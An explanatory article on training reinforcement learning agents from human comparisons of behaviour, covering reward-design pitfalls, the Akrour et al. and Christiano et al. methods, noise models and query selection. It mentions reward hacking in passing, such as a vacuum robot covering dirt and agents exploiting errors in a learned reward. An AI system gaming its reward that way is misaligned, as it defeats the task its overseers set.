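# Training reinforcement learning agents from human comparisons of action sequences

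## Why a person compares behaviours instead of writing a reward function

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a computer program by asking a person which of two examples of its behaviour is better. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write it well. In preference-based methods, the person's comparisons replace that rule.

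One example is training the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers use as a test problem, to do a backflip. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At every time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the height of the body and the speeds of the joints, and sends back an action, which here is the force to apply at each of three joints. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one full run, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory. A reward function gives a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the sum of those numbers as high as possible.

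So what number should each step of a backflip get? OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes one attempt, which in slightly tidied notation is

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,e + 0.05\,s),$$

where $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the height of the body, $e$ the forces at the joints multiplied by the joint speeds, and $s$ the speed of backward sliding. The formula took two hours to write, and the Hopper did learn to flip with it. The same team also trained a Hopper from about 900 answers to the question of which of two clips came closer to a backflip. Answering took less than an hour, and the team thought the resulting flip a good deal more elegant. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the announcement, note that they gave these answers themselves, so this is the researchers' verdict on their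 own work and should count as an illustration. But the formula does show where the difficulty lies. It has no term for landing upright, and nothing about backflips tells a designer that the weight on height should be 0.3.

### What goes wrong with hand-written rewards

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why reward functions are hard to write. One is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no more dirt can earn the reward by covering the dirt instead of removing it.

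Another problem with writing a reward function is that it often requires shaping, which means rewarding things that usually accompany success. If the Hopper earned reward only for a completed backflip, an agent that begins with random movements would almost never earn any, and would have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore also reward things such as height, and the agent maximises them even when they no longer accompany success. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found shaping in 13 of them. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which is usually sensible but discourages the car from moving to a safer lane when a pedestrian ahead behaves unpredictably.

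Designers also struggle to set rewards for catastrophes. If an event must never happen, its reward ought to be minus infinity, but standard algorithms break down on infinite rewards, so the designer picks a finite number. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of medical treatment that gave a patient's death a reward of −60. Any such number sets how much a death weighs against everything else in the reward function, and it's hard to see what could justify −60 over −600.

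Knox and colleagues worked out what such exchange rates amount to for cars. They took three drives: one that arrives, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. For nine of the papers they could calculate the total reward $G$ of each drive, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than the parked car. For the other two they asked how much risk of crashing the reward function would accept. Let $p$ be the chance of arriving at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying put:

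$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With totals of 0, 1 and −9, for instance, $p$ is 0.9, so a car that crashed on one trip in eleven would still score better by driving than by staying at home. Neither of the two real functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American 16-year-old. Under the stricter one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would still score better by driving. One of the nine came from a racing game, where this matters less. One argument for small penalties is that an agent that drives badly at first and is penalised heavily for it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

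The fourth difficulty is the trade-off between aims. A good drive is quick, safe, legal, comfortable and fuel-efficient, and a reward function has to weight these aims and combine them into one number. Akrour (2024), in the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, adds that small changes in the weights can produce large changes in behaviour, and that some tasks, such as those in healthcare, need different weights for different people.

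In practice, designers deal with these problems by trial and error. Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had trained an agent, looked at what it did, changed the reward, and trained again. Knox and colleagues object that a reward function tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and setting used to tune it. A designer who works this way is also already judging behaviour and translating those judgments into weights by hand. Preference-based reinforcement learning still relies on a person to judge behaviour, but it automates the translation.

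These reasons for using comparisons don't apply when the environment already supplies a sensible numerical reward. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the examples of passengers' waiting time in lift control and the distance covered by a robot learning to walk. Comparisons also don't eliminate reward hacking, because an agent that maximises an estimate of what a person wants can exploit errors in that estimate.

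### What each way of teaching demands

To write a reward function, a person must turn the goal into measurable quantities and weights. They can instead demonstrate the task, so that the agent can imitate it or an algorithm can infer a reward function from it, but then they must be able to do the task with the robot's body. Christiano and colleagues point to robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which people can hardly steer through the desired movement. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that agents taught this way struggle to outperform their teacher, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do. If the agent produces the behaviour and the person only judges it, every example is at least something the robot can physically perform, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag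 pointed out in *Preference-based policy learning* (2011).

A person who corrects single actions ("in this position, push harder with the ankle") doesn't have to demonstrate the whole behaviour. They still have to know the right action, though, and few people know what it is in the middle of a backflip.

A person could score the agent without such knowledge, by watching it and awarding points in place of the reward function. But reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch. Scoring only a sample of clips would take less time, but people find it hard to score consistently. A clumsy half-turn might earn seven out of ten in the first minutes, when the Hopper mostly falls over, but only three an hour later. Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent about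 which clip was better than about how good a clip was. Knox and colleagues were not training agents from comparisons, but they relied on the same difference when they tested reward functions against the judgment that a parked car is better than a crashed one.

Comparing two behaviours requires only that the person recognise the better one. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, call it the least demanding of the options they consider. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked 12 people to compare movements of a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, then compared their answers to a standard workload questionnaire with those of 12 other people who had taught by moving a robot arm with their hands. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparing and 31.7 for demonstrating. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparing and 24.2 for demonstrating, but that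 difference could easily be chance in groups this small, and most of it disappeared once physical demand was left out. The people comparing were also given a note on which aspect of the movement to watch, and such notes lowered workload in the same study. Comparing therefore clearly takes less physical effort than demonstrating, but it is less certain that it takes much less mental effort.

The drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries very little information. A demonstration of a backflip shows the whole movement, whereas the answer "the left one" gives a single bit. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward function fitted to such answers may reward a feature that only happened to accompany the better behaviour.

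### The loop, and the sense in which an answer corrects the agent

Methods differ in the details, but nearly all of them repeat the same four steps.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program picks two trajectories or clips and shows them to the person. Such a pair is a query.
3. The person says which is better, and the program records the answer as a label.
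4. The program updates its estimate of what the person wants so that it fits the labels collected so far, and trains the policy on the new estimate.

The estimate in step 4 is usually a reward model, a function that predicts how much reward the agent should get at each timestep. Some methods adjust the policy directly, without a reward model. Either way, the updated policy produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

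Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback* that this loop lets a person "spot and correct" undesired behaviour. The correction is rather indirect. Suppose both clips show the Hopper falling over, once forwards and once backwards. The person wants neither, but picks the backward fall because it is nearer to a backflip. This answer pushes the reward model towards a higher total reward for the backward fall, but it doesn't specify the right action or even indicate that both clips were failures. Further training of the agent then makes actions with a higher predicted reward more likely, and the next clips may show a fall with more rotation.

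The effect of a person's answer depends on what the reward model infers from it. If the model attributes the preference to the rotation, the answer will improve the agent's behaviour in many situations the person never saw. But the same honest answer will teach the agent something useless if the model attributes the preference to the position of the foot at the start of the clip, and more answers will be needed to correct the error. A person who takes hold of the robot and changes its path gives a stronger correction, because the data then include the better movement itself.

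### Comparing actions, states or trajectories

A person can also compare things other than stretches of behaviour. Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference, and the choice among them determines how the work is divided between the person and the algorithm.

An action preference, $a_1 \succ_s a_2$, means that action $a_1$ is better than $a_2$ in state $s$ (the situation the agent is in). Action preferences are very convenient for the algorithm because, if they reflect everything that will follow, the best policy is to pick the preferred action in each state. But the person then has to consider everything that will follow. For example, a person can't tell whether the agent should bend its knee harder or ease off at a given moment without knowing how the rest of the flip will go.

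A state preference, $s_1 \succ s_2$, means that being in state $s_1$ is better than being in state $s_2$. The person no longer has to compare actions but still has to look ahead, since being upside down in mid-air is good if the agent can finish the rotation and bad if it can't. The algorithm needs information about which actions lead to which states before it can turn the preference into a policy.

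Chess players have recorded judgements of both moves and positions for decades, and Fürnkranz and colleagues use their notation as an example. Annotators mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and have separate symbols for positions, such as "White has the upper hand". An excellent move may still leave the player in a poor position if it was the only way to avoid immediate defeat. Everyone agrees that having the upper hand is better than being slightly ahead, but the symbols don't show how many more games it wins.

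A person gives a trajectory preference, $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$, by watching two runs and saying which was better. They don't have to predict the outcomes, because the runs show them. Wirth and colleagues say this arguably makes trajectory preferences the least demanding kind, though they base this on what the question involves, not on a user study. Trajectory preferences are also the most general kind. An action preference is a trajectory preference between two single-step runs, and a state preference can be rewritten in a similar way.

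Comparing behaviours spares the person a difficulty that the algorithm then faces as the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which steps of the trajectory caused the preference. One comparison of two runs of several hundred steps reveals almost nothing about which steps mattered, and only many comparisons of different runs can narrow it down. Shorter clips make the problem smaller but give the person less context to judge by. Credit assignment is also harder when the two runs begin in different situations, because the person may prefer the better start rather than the better behaviour. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle this. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues reported that their method learned even though the clips it used generally began in different states.

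A person may also have no preference between two behaviours. If one treatment is more effective and another less toxic, a doctor may decline to rank them. The framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues allows for this by assuming only a partial order, in which some pairs of trajectories are better or worse and others are incomparable. A numerical reward function cannot represent incomparability, since any two totals are either equal or one is larger. Methods that fit a reward model to comparisons therefore still reduce each trajectory to a single number, as hand-written rewards do. That number still reflects trade-offs between aims, but the person makes them case by case while looking at actual behaviour, and never has to state them as weights.

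### From 2011 to language models

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two 2011 papers that introduced the idea independently, one by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag and the other by Cheng and others. The second was an early version of the 2012 framework of Fürnkranz and colleagues. Akrour's group continued to use whole trajectories, notably in *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), on problems small enough that hand-made descriptions of the behaviour sufficed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues switched to clips of one or two seconds and to neural networks, which made it feasible to train agents on simulated robots and video games. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came into use a few years later, at first for the same idea and then for a wider range of feedback. Under that name, the technique became a standard part of training large language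 models, with people comparing written answers.

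## The method of Akrour et al., which compares whole trajectories

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag became interested in preference-based reinforcement learning through the problem of training robot swarms. An engineer may know what a swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot must do. The engineer then can't write a reward function for a single robot or demonstrate its task, but can still compare two attempts. Simulators help little, because the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and real robots differ slightly from one another.

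### From 2011 to 2014

*Preference-based policy learning* implemented the loop of showing, comparing and updating in 2011. Before each demonstration, the robot tried new policies without the person watching and used a score fitted to the person's earlier rankings to choose which to show.

The policy was a small neural network with 121 parameters. Scoring those parameters directly didn't work, because a tiny change in one of them can make a robot turn left instead of right at a wall and so change everything it does afterwards. The algorithm therefore scored the robot's log, which recorded its sensor and motor readings at every time step. It grouped similar readings into clusters, without needing a person to label them. It then described each trajectory by the fraction of time spent in each cluster and gave each cluster a weight.

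In a simulated maze, a robot trained this way reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the person had to judge every policy the search produced. A program simulated the person in both cases. The method reduced human effort but required a good deal of work from the robot, which made about 70 unwatched runs between demonstrations.

Clusters the robot had never visited got a weight of zero, so the score did not reward exploration. The 2011 algorithm compensated with a bonus for trajectories that differed from earlier ones. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced the bonus with a more principled rule. Many sets of weights fit a handful of answers equally well, and the new rule took all of them into account when choosing the next demonstration. They tested it on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing monthly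 drug doses for a cancer patient. In both, about 15 answers from a program standing in for a person were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration.

APRIL did not model the person's mistakes. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour and colleagues added such a model, along with a full probability distribution over the weights, and tested the method on a real robot. *Programming by Feedback* (2014) applied the same approach to harder control problems. The new name reflects a wider ambition, since the method can in principle tune any program whose output a person can judge.

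### One round of the 2014 algorithm

The algorithm describes each trajectory by a list of features $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$. In a gridworld, where the agent moves between the cells of a grid, $y_i$ is the time the agent spends in cell $i$, with later steps counting for less. The algorithm then assumes that the person scores trajectories with a utility function that is a weighted sum of the features:

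$$U(y) = w \cdot y = w_1 y_1 + \dots + w_n y_n.$$

The features are known, but the algorithm must learn the weights $w$. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not change any comparison, so the algorithm fixes the length of $w$ at 1 and learns only its direction. It starts by treating every direction as equally likely, then repeats four steps.

1. It searches for a policy whose trajectory would be worth comparing with the best one so far.
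2. The agent runs that policy once while the person watches.
3. The person says whether the new trajectory is better or worse than the best so far.
4. For each possible $w$, the algorithm works out how likely a person with those weights would have been to give this answer. It multiplies the probability of $w$ by that number and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Step 4 produces the posterior distribution, which represents everything the algorithm has inferred from the answers. A computer can't store every possible weight vector, so the program keeps a large sample of them (10,000 in the gridworld of *Interactive Robot Education*) and adjusts the probability of each. If the person preferred the new trajectory, it becomes the best so far. The person can stop at any time, and the algorithm then returns the policy with the highest average utility under the posterior.

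The weighted sum is also how this method handles the credit assignment problem. The person judges a whole trajectory, but its features are sums over time steps, so the weights imply a reward for each step. In the gridworld, $w_i$ is the reward for being in cell $i$, so the method has to learn which of the 25 cells the person likes the agent to be in, rather than which of the 300 steps pleased them. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then find the best policy for any given $w$.

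Each query compares a new trajectory with the best one so far. The person has already seen the best one, so this halves the viewing. It also simplifies step 1, because the algorithm has to find one policy instead of a pair. However, the person has to compare the new trajectory with a memory, and the most informative pair may not include the best trajectory so far.

### Allowing for wrong answers

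People make mistakes, especially when two trajectories are almost equally good. Let $z = w \cdot (y - y')$ be the utility margin, meaning how much better the first trajectory $y$ is than the second trajectory $y'$ in the person's own view. The 2014 paper uses a ridge noise model, in which a noise level $d$ sets how large a margin must be before mistakes stop:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z < -d,\\[2pt] \dfrac{d+z}{2d} & \text{if } -d \le z \le d,\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } z > d. \end{cases}$$

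With $d = 0.4$, a person comparing two equally good trajectories picks each with probability 0.5. If the first is better by 0.2, they pick it with probability $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, and if it is better by more than 0.4, they always pick it. Most earlier work had used a normally distributed error or a logistic function, which allow mistakes however large the margin. Akrour and colleagues preferred the ridge model partly because $d$ is easier to interpret, since it has the same units as utility.

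The algorithm isn't given $d$. It could assume that each person has one fixed noise level and estimate it along with the weights, but a single large mistake would then badly distort the estimates. Suppose the person answers nineteen questions sensibly and on the twentieth picks a trajectory that is worse by 0.8. Under a fixed noise level, the true weights are consistent with that answer only if $d$ is at least 0.8 for all twenty questions. The nineteen sensible answers would then also be treated as very noisy, and would provide little information about the weights. Some wrong set of weights may then fit the answers better than the true one.

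The algorithm therefore assumes a fresh noise level for every answer, with all values between 0 and some maximum $M$ equally likely. One slip then says nothing about the reliability of the other answers. This also suits cases where the person changes their mind, or where several people take turns. The price is caution, because the algorithm may need more answers to reach the same conclusion. Averaging the ridge model over $d$ gives

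$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac12 + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right)$$

for margins smaller than $M$ in either direction, and 0 or 1 beyond that. The curve is a smooth S, very close to what a bell-curve error would give. Someone still has to choose $M$, and a mistake on a margin larger than $M$ would rule out the true weights altogether.

*Interactive Robot Education* reports a trial in which the researchers themselves taught an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. They triggered the e-puck's front sensors to answer "better" and its back sensors to answer "worse". In all five runs, five answers or fewer were enough to produce a policy that reached the target. In one run, the third answer mistakenly favoured a trajectory that had spent much less time at the target. The weight on "nothing in sight" then rose above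 all the others and the next policy went wrong, but the algorithm recovered one round later. The result is encouraging, but the problem was very small, with 16 states and five possible actions.

### Choosing which trajectory to show

The obvious trajectory to show next is the one with the highest average utility under the posterior. But a safe choice of this kind can be a poor question. Suppose there are two features and only two possibilities for the weights, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each with probability one half. In other words, the person cares only about the first feature or only about the second. The best trajectory so far has features $(0.6, 0.6)$, and the algorithm can show one of two candidates:

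| Candidate | Utility if $w=(1,0)$ | Utility if $w=(0,1)$ | Average utility | Average utility of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.7, 0.7)$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $(1, 0.1)$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.8 |

The balanced candidate beats the best so far whatever the weights are, so the person will choose it and end up with 0.7. The lopsided candidate is worse on average, but a person who cares about the first feature will choose it and get 1, while a person who cares about the second will reject it and keep the 0.6 they already had. The average of these two outcomes is 0.8, which is higher than 0.7, so the algorithm shows the lopsided candidate.

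The last column is the expected utility of selection. With $y^*$ for the best trajectory so far, it is

$$\mathrm{EUS}(y) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(w\cdot y,\; w \cdot y^*)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the posterior. It favours candidates that some plausible people would love, because a person who dislikes one can reject it at no cost beyond the time spent watching. The answer also tends to be informative. In the example, both kinds of person would give the same answer about the balanced candidate, so the algorithm would learn nothing about the weights. If the person prefers the lopsided one, the probability of $(1,0)$ rises from 50% to 92% under the noise model with $M = 1$.

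The algorithm's goal, though, is a good policy after the person answers, and a good pair of trajectories is only a means to that. Expected posterior utility directly measures how good that policy would be. To compute it for a candidate, the algorithm would update the posterior for each of the two possible answers, find the best behaviour the agent could then produce, and average the two results. In the example, a person who prefers $(1, 0.1)$ might like $(1.2, 0)$ even more, and expected posterior utility would count that further improvement while the expected utility of selection does not. But finding the best behaviour is a complete reinforcement learning problem, and the algorithm would have to solve two of them for every candidate.

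A result from product recommendation removes this cost. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied systems that ask a customer to pick a favourite from a set, and showed that the most useful set to ask about is also the best set to recommend. The argument is short if the person makes no mistakes:

- Take any pair of trajectories. Let A be the best behaviour the agent could produce after one answer, and B the best after the other.
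- Now show A and B themselves. The person picks whichever they like more, and this is at least as good for them as getting A after one answer to the old question and B after the other. The expected utility of selection of the new pair is therefore at least as high as the expected posterior utility of the old one.
- For any single pair, the expected utility of selection is never higher than the expected posterior utility, because the algorithm can always return the trajectory the person chose.

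So the highest value is the same under both criteria, and a pair that maximises the cheap one also maximises the expensive one.

The proof assumes correct answers and a free choice of both trajectories, and neither holds exactly here. Akrour and colleagues proved that the best value of the error-free criterion, which takes less computation, is within about $M/20$ of the best expected posterior utility with noisy answers. They therefore ignore mistakes when choosing a trajectory and allow for them only when updating the posterior. They have no such bound for the loss from always reusing the best trajectory so far. A related theorem guarantees at least 75% of the optimum when answers are correct and one of the two trajectories has the highest average utility of all. The best trajectory so far probably comes close to that average utility but may not reach it.

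The algorithm still has to find a policy with a high expected utility of selection. It can't treat this quantity as a reward because the formula contains a maximum, so it solves a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems instead. It draws one weight vector from the posterior and trains a policy for it. It then averages all the weight vectors under which this policy beats the best so far, trains a new policy on that average, and repeats the averaging and training. Each repetition leaves the expected utility of selection the same or higher. The search settled in fewer than 10 repetitions, and the program ran it from 10 different starting draws because it can get stuck at a local optimum. In the two-feature example, a search that starts from $(1,0)$ leads to the lopsided trajectory and stays there, since the average leaves out the weight vectors of people who would dislike that trajectory.

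### How many answers the tasks took

*Programming by Feedback* covers four tasks. An interaction here means one new demonstration and one answer.

| Task | Set-up | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 cells, and half of all attempted moves fail | about 30 |
| Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall | reach a target pose such as a raised hand | 10 with 13 states, 24 with 20 states |
| Cartpole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 2 |
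| Bicycle | keep a simulated bicycle upright for up to 30,000 steps | 15 |

These numbers are very small, but they need context. Scripted teachers compared the demonstrations in the gridworld and cartpole experiments. The cartpole teacher preferred whichever demonstration lasted longer, with some added noise. The bicycle figure also comes from one setting of simulated noise. The Nao was a real robot, but each of its demonstrations was only ten actions long, and its figures are averages over just five runs.

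The cartpole result is due more to the set-up than to the power of comparisons. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four cases, so almost all the information the agent needed must have come from elsewhere. The algorithm had 33,000 recorded examples of how the cart and pole respond to each action. It also described each trajectory with only nine features, each measuring the time spent near one combination of the pole's angle and speed. One of these combinations was close to the balanced position, so the answers only had to give its feature the highest weight.

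In the gridworld, by contrast, the features made learning slow. They recorded the time spent in each of 25 cells but not which cells were neighbours, so an answer that favoured one cell gave the algorithm no information about the cell beside it. Akrour and colleagues attribute the 30 interactions to this representation.

Akrour et al. compare their results with those in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, which Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published in 2012. Wilson's method needed about 15 queries for cartpole and about 20 for the bicycle, while Akrour's needed 2 and 15. Wilson's program shows a person two short clips that begin in the same state, and assumes that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. It keeps a distribution over policies rather than over utility weights. In Wilson's experiments the teacher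 was also a program, which compared the clips with a nearly optimal policy.

Akrour and colleagues attribute their advantage on the bicycle task to having about a fifth as many quantities to learn. That is plausible, since the policies in Wilson's bicycle experiment had 100 parameters. But the tasks also differed. Wilson's cartpole task was harder, because the agent had to keep the cart near the middle of its track as well as balance the pole. On the bicycle, Akrour's agent had the harder task, because it chose from a continuous range of actions rather than the five available to Wilson's.

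The number of queries also doesn't reflect how much the person has to watch. A bicycle clip in Wilson's experiment lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, so 20 queries with two clips each come to 12,000 steps. A single successful demonstration in the 2014 experiment lasted 30,000 steps. Wilson and colleagues chose short clips, arguing that a person can assess them more easily than whole solutions.

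A drawback of short clips is that someone must decide where they start. Most starting positions for the bicycle lead to a fall that no policy can prevent, and comparing two unavoidable falls tells the agent nothing useful. Wilson and colleagues therefore started every bicycle clip close to balance, which requires some knowledge of the task and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. This choice of start mattered so much that random queries did almost as well as carefully selected ones. Selection mattered far more on the mountain car, where it took over 500 random queries to match 50 selected ones.

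### What happens when the algorithm underrates the person

The gridworld experiment also produced a result the team had not expected. The noise model has one setting for the person's reliability, the maximum noise level $M$, and a higher $M$ means a less reliable person. Because the teacher was scripted, the experimenters could set its true $M$ separately from the value the algorithm assumed. They set the true value to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The algorithm assumed either the correct value or a higher one, and with the higher value it treated the teacher as less reliable than it was.

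The agent learned faster from more reliable teachers, and the assumed value mattered less. But the assumed value also changed how many mistakes the teacher made. A teacher with a true maximum of 0.25 gave more wrong answers when the algorithm assumed 1 than when it assumed 0.25, even though the same program generated the answers.

The maximum that the algorithm assumes affects how hard its questions are for the teacher. Suppose two sets of weights disagree about which trajectory is better, each by a margin of 0.1. One answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 7.6 if the algorithm assumes a maximum of 0.25, but by a factor of only 2 if it assumes 1. With the higher maximum, the estimate of what the teacher wants improves more slowly, and so do the demonstrations. Poor demonstrations tend to be about equally poor, so the margin between them is small and the teacher is more likely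 to choose the wrong one. For the reliable teacher, the chance of a wrong answer is 12% at a margin of 0.1 and 36% at a margin of 0.02. The extra mistakes make the estimate worse, which makes the next question harder as well.

The same loop can also reduce errors. When the algorithm assumed the correct value for the reliable teacher, the demonstrations soon became good enough for the teacher to tell apart, and the error rate fell quickly. Whatever value the algorithm assumed, mistakes were most common in the first rounds, when every trajectory was bad. The early questions are especially important because wrong answers to them lead to worse questions later.

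This result does not show that an algorithm should assume its teacher is always right. The experimenters never set the assumed value below the true one, so they didn't test what happens when the algorithm overrates the person. The e-puck trial shows that people make mistakes even on easy tasks, and Akrour and colleagues recommend only limited trust in the teacher. The result also comes from one small gridworld with a simulated teacher. Real people, unlike the simulated teacher, might for instance lose interest after a run of pointless questions, a danger that Akrour and colleagues mention but did not measure.

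### Features, scale and viewing time

The method depends heavily on its features. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of weights can represent it, and more answers won't help. For example, a list of the time spent in each state barely distinguishes a smooth movement from a jerky one that passes through the same states in a different order. With the clusters used in the 2011 and 2012 papers, people didn't have to design features, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as they get finer. The clusters also can't capture anything the sensors don't detect. The maze robot could sense only 6 cm ahead, so it couldn't distinguish between places far from a wall. For the 2014 tasks, the researchers went back to choosing features by hand.

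The tasks were small as well. The gridworld and the Nao had at most 25 states, and the other two problems had two and four state variables. Even there, the algorithm needed a lot of data besides the person's answers. It learned how actions change the state from 1,000 random examples in the gridworld and on the Nao, and from 33,000 for the cartpole. Wirth and colleagues say that collecting enough such examples in advance is unrealistic in many settings. They add that the 2014 algorithm searches for the best possible demonstration before every question, which reduces the number of answers it needs but can waste a lot of the agent's experience early on, when the estimate guiding the search is still poor.

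Finally, the person has to watch whole trajectories, which must all start from the same situation. Akrour and colleagues thought that a person's dislike of a long trajectory often comes from one or two stretches of behaviour, and suggested that a future version of the method might ask the person directly whether the problem was, say, the robot's dancing or its running.

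## The method of Christiano et al., which compares short clips

The 2014 algorithm could not have learned an Atari video game from the pixels on the screen. It needed a short list of features, which nobody could write for such a game, and it solved a series of reinforcement learning problems before every question. On the hardware that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, one training run on an Atari game took about a day. At that speed, a search like the one in 2014, with up to ten repetitions from each of ten starting points, could have taken months per question.

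Christiano et al. therefore replace the hand-made features and their weights with a neural network that predicts a reward from what the agent observes and does at one time step. They show the person clips of one to two seconds, because whole trajectories would take them about ten times as much human time per comparison. They also train a single policy continuously instead of searching for a new one before each question.

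Akrour and colleagues tracked a probability distribution over all their weights, but a neural network has far too many parameters for that. The 2017 program instead searches for parameters that fit the answers well, and roughly estimates its uncertainty by fitting three networks and checking where their predictions differ. It also has no counterpart to the theorems about which question is most useful.

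### Three processes that run at once

The program divides the usual loop of acting, asking and learning among three processes. The first trains the policy on the reward model's predictions and passes the trajectories to the second. The second cuts clips from recent trajectories and asks the person to compare them in pairs. The third fits the reward model to the person's answers and sends the updated model back to the first.

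The three processes run at the same time. According to OpenAI, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while a person spent less than an hour answering questions about the backflip. The reward model scores all of that experience, though the person sees only a tiny part of it.

The reward keeps changing while the policy learns to maximise it, so an action that earned a high reward an hour ago may earn a low one now. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. These methods learn from the policy's latest experience, so out-of-date rewards soon stop affecting training. For the robots, the team used a version called TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. They also added a small bonus for varied actions, because a policy that has settled into one way of moving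 may explore too little to adapt when the reward changes.

Other reinforcement learning algorithms store and reuse old experience. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, made one of these work with a changing reward by storing the steps without their rewards. The current reward model scores each step whenever the algorithm reuses it.

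### From answers to a reward model

The person has four possible answers: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. The program discards "can't tell" answers and records each of the others as a pair of numbers, $(\mu(1), \mu(2))$, the share of the preference given to each clip. The pair is $(1, 0)$ if the person prefers clip 1, $(0, 1)$ if they prefer clip 2, and $(1/2, 1/2)$ for a tie.

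To learn from these labels, the program needs a rule that turns predicted rewards into a predicted answer. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model, and let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of its predicted rewards over all the steps of a clip $\sigma$. The rule is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

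This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. Here the clips take the place of the players, and the person comparing them decides which one wins.

The program then measures how badly the predictions fit the labels with the cross-entropy loss,

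$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( \mu(1) \ln \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \ln \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big),$$

where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs. For a clear preference, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Confident correct predictions cost almost nothing and confident wrong ones cost a lot.

If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. The loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$ if they choose clip 1 and $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$ if they choose clip 2.

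The formula gives large mistakes almost no probability. If the predicted sums differ by 10, the chance that the person picks the worse clip is about 1 in 22,000. But a person can press the wrong key just as easily when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, with each clip equally likely. In the example, the probability of choosing clip 1 becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708$.

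| Person's answer | Loss | Loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| Clip 2 is better | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| Tie | 0.813 | 0.788 |

The allowance changes the loss only slightly here, but it changes it a lot for gross mistakes. When the sums differ by 10, picking the worse clip gives a loss of 10 under the plain formula and only 3 with the allowance. More importantly, with the allowance such an answer has almost no influence on the reward model, because changing the predictions slightly would hardly reduce the loss.

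The formula also assumes that a person judges a clip only by the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dispute this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). The instructions to the contractors who compared the clips encouraged them to judge as the formula assumes. They were told to select the clip "in which better things happen", consider only events they could see, and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. If the agent had died before an Atari clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play.

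### How single steps get their rewards

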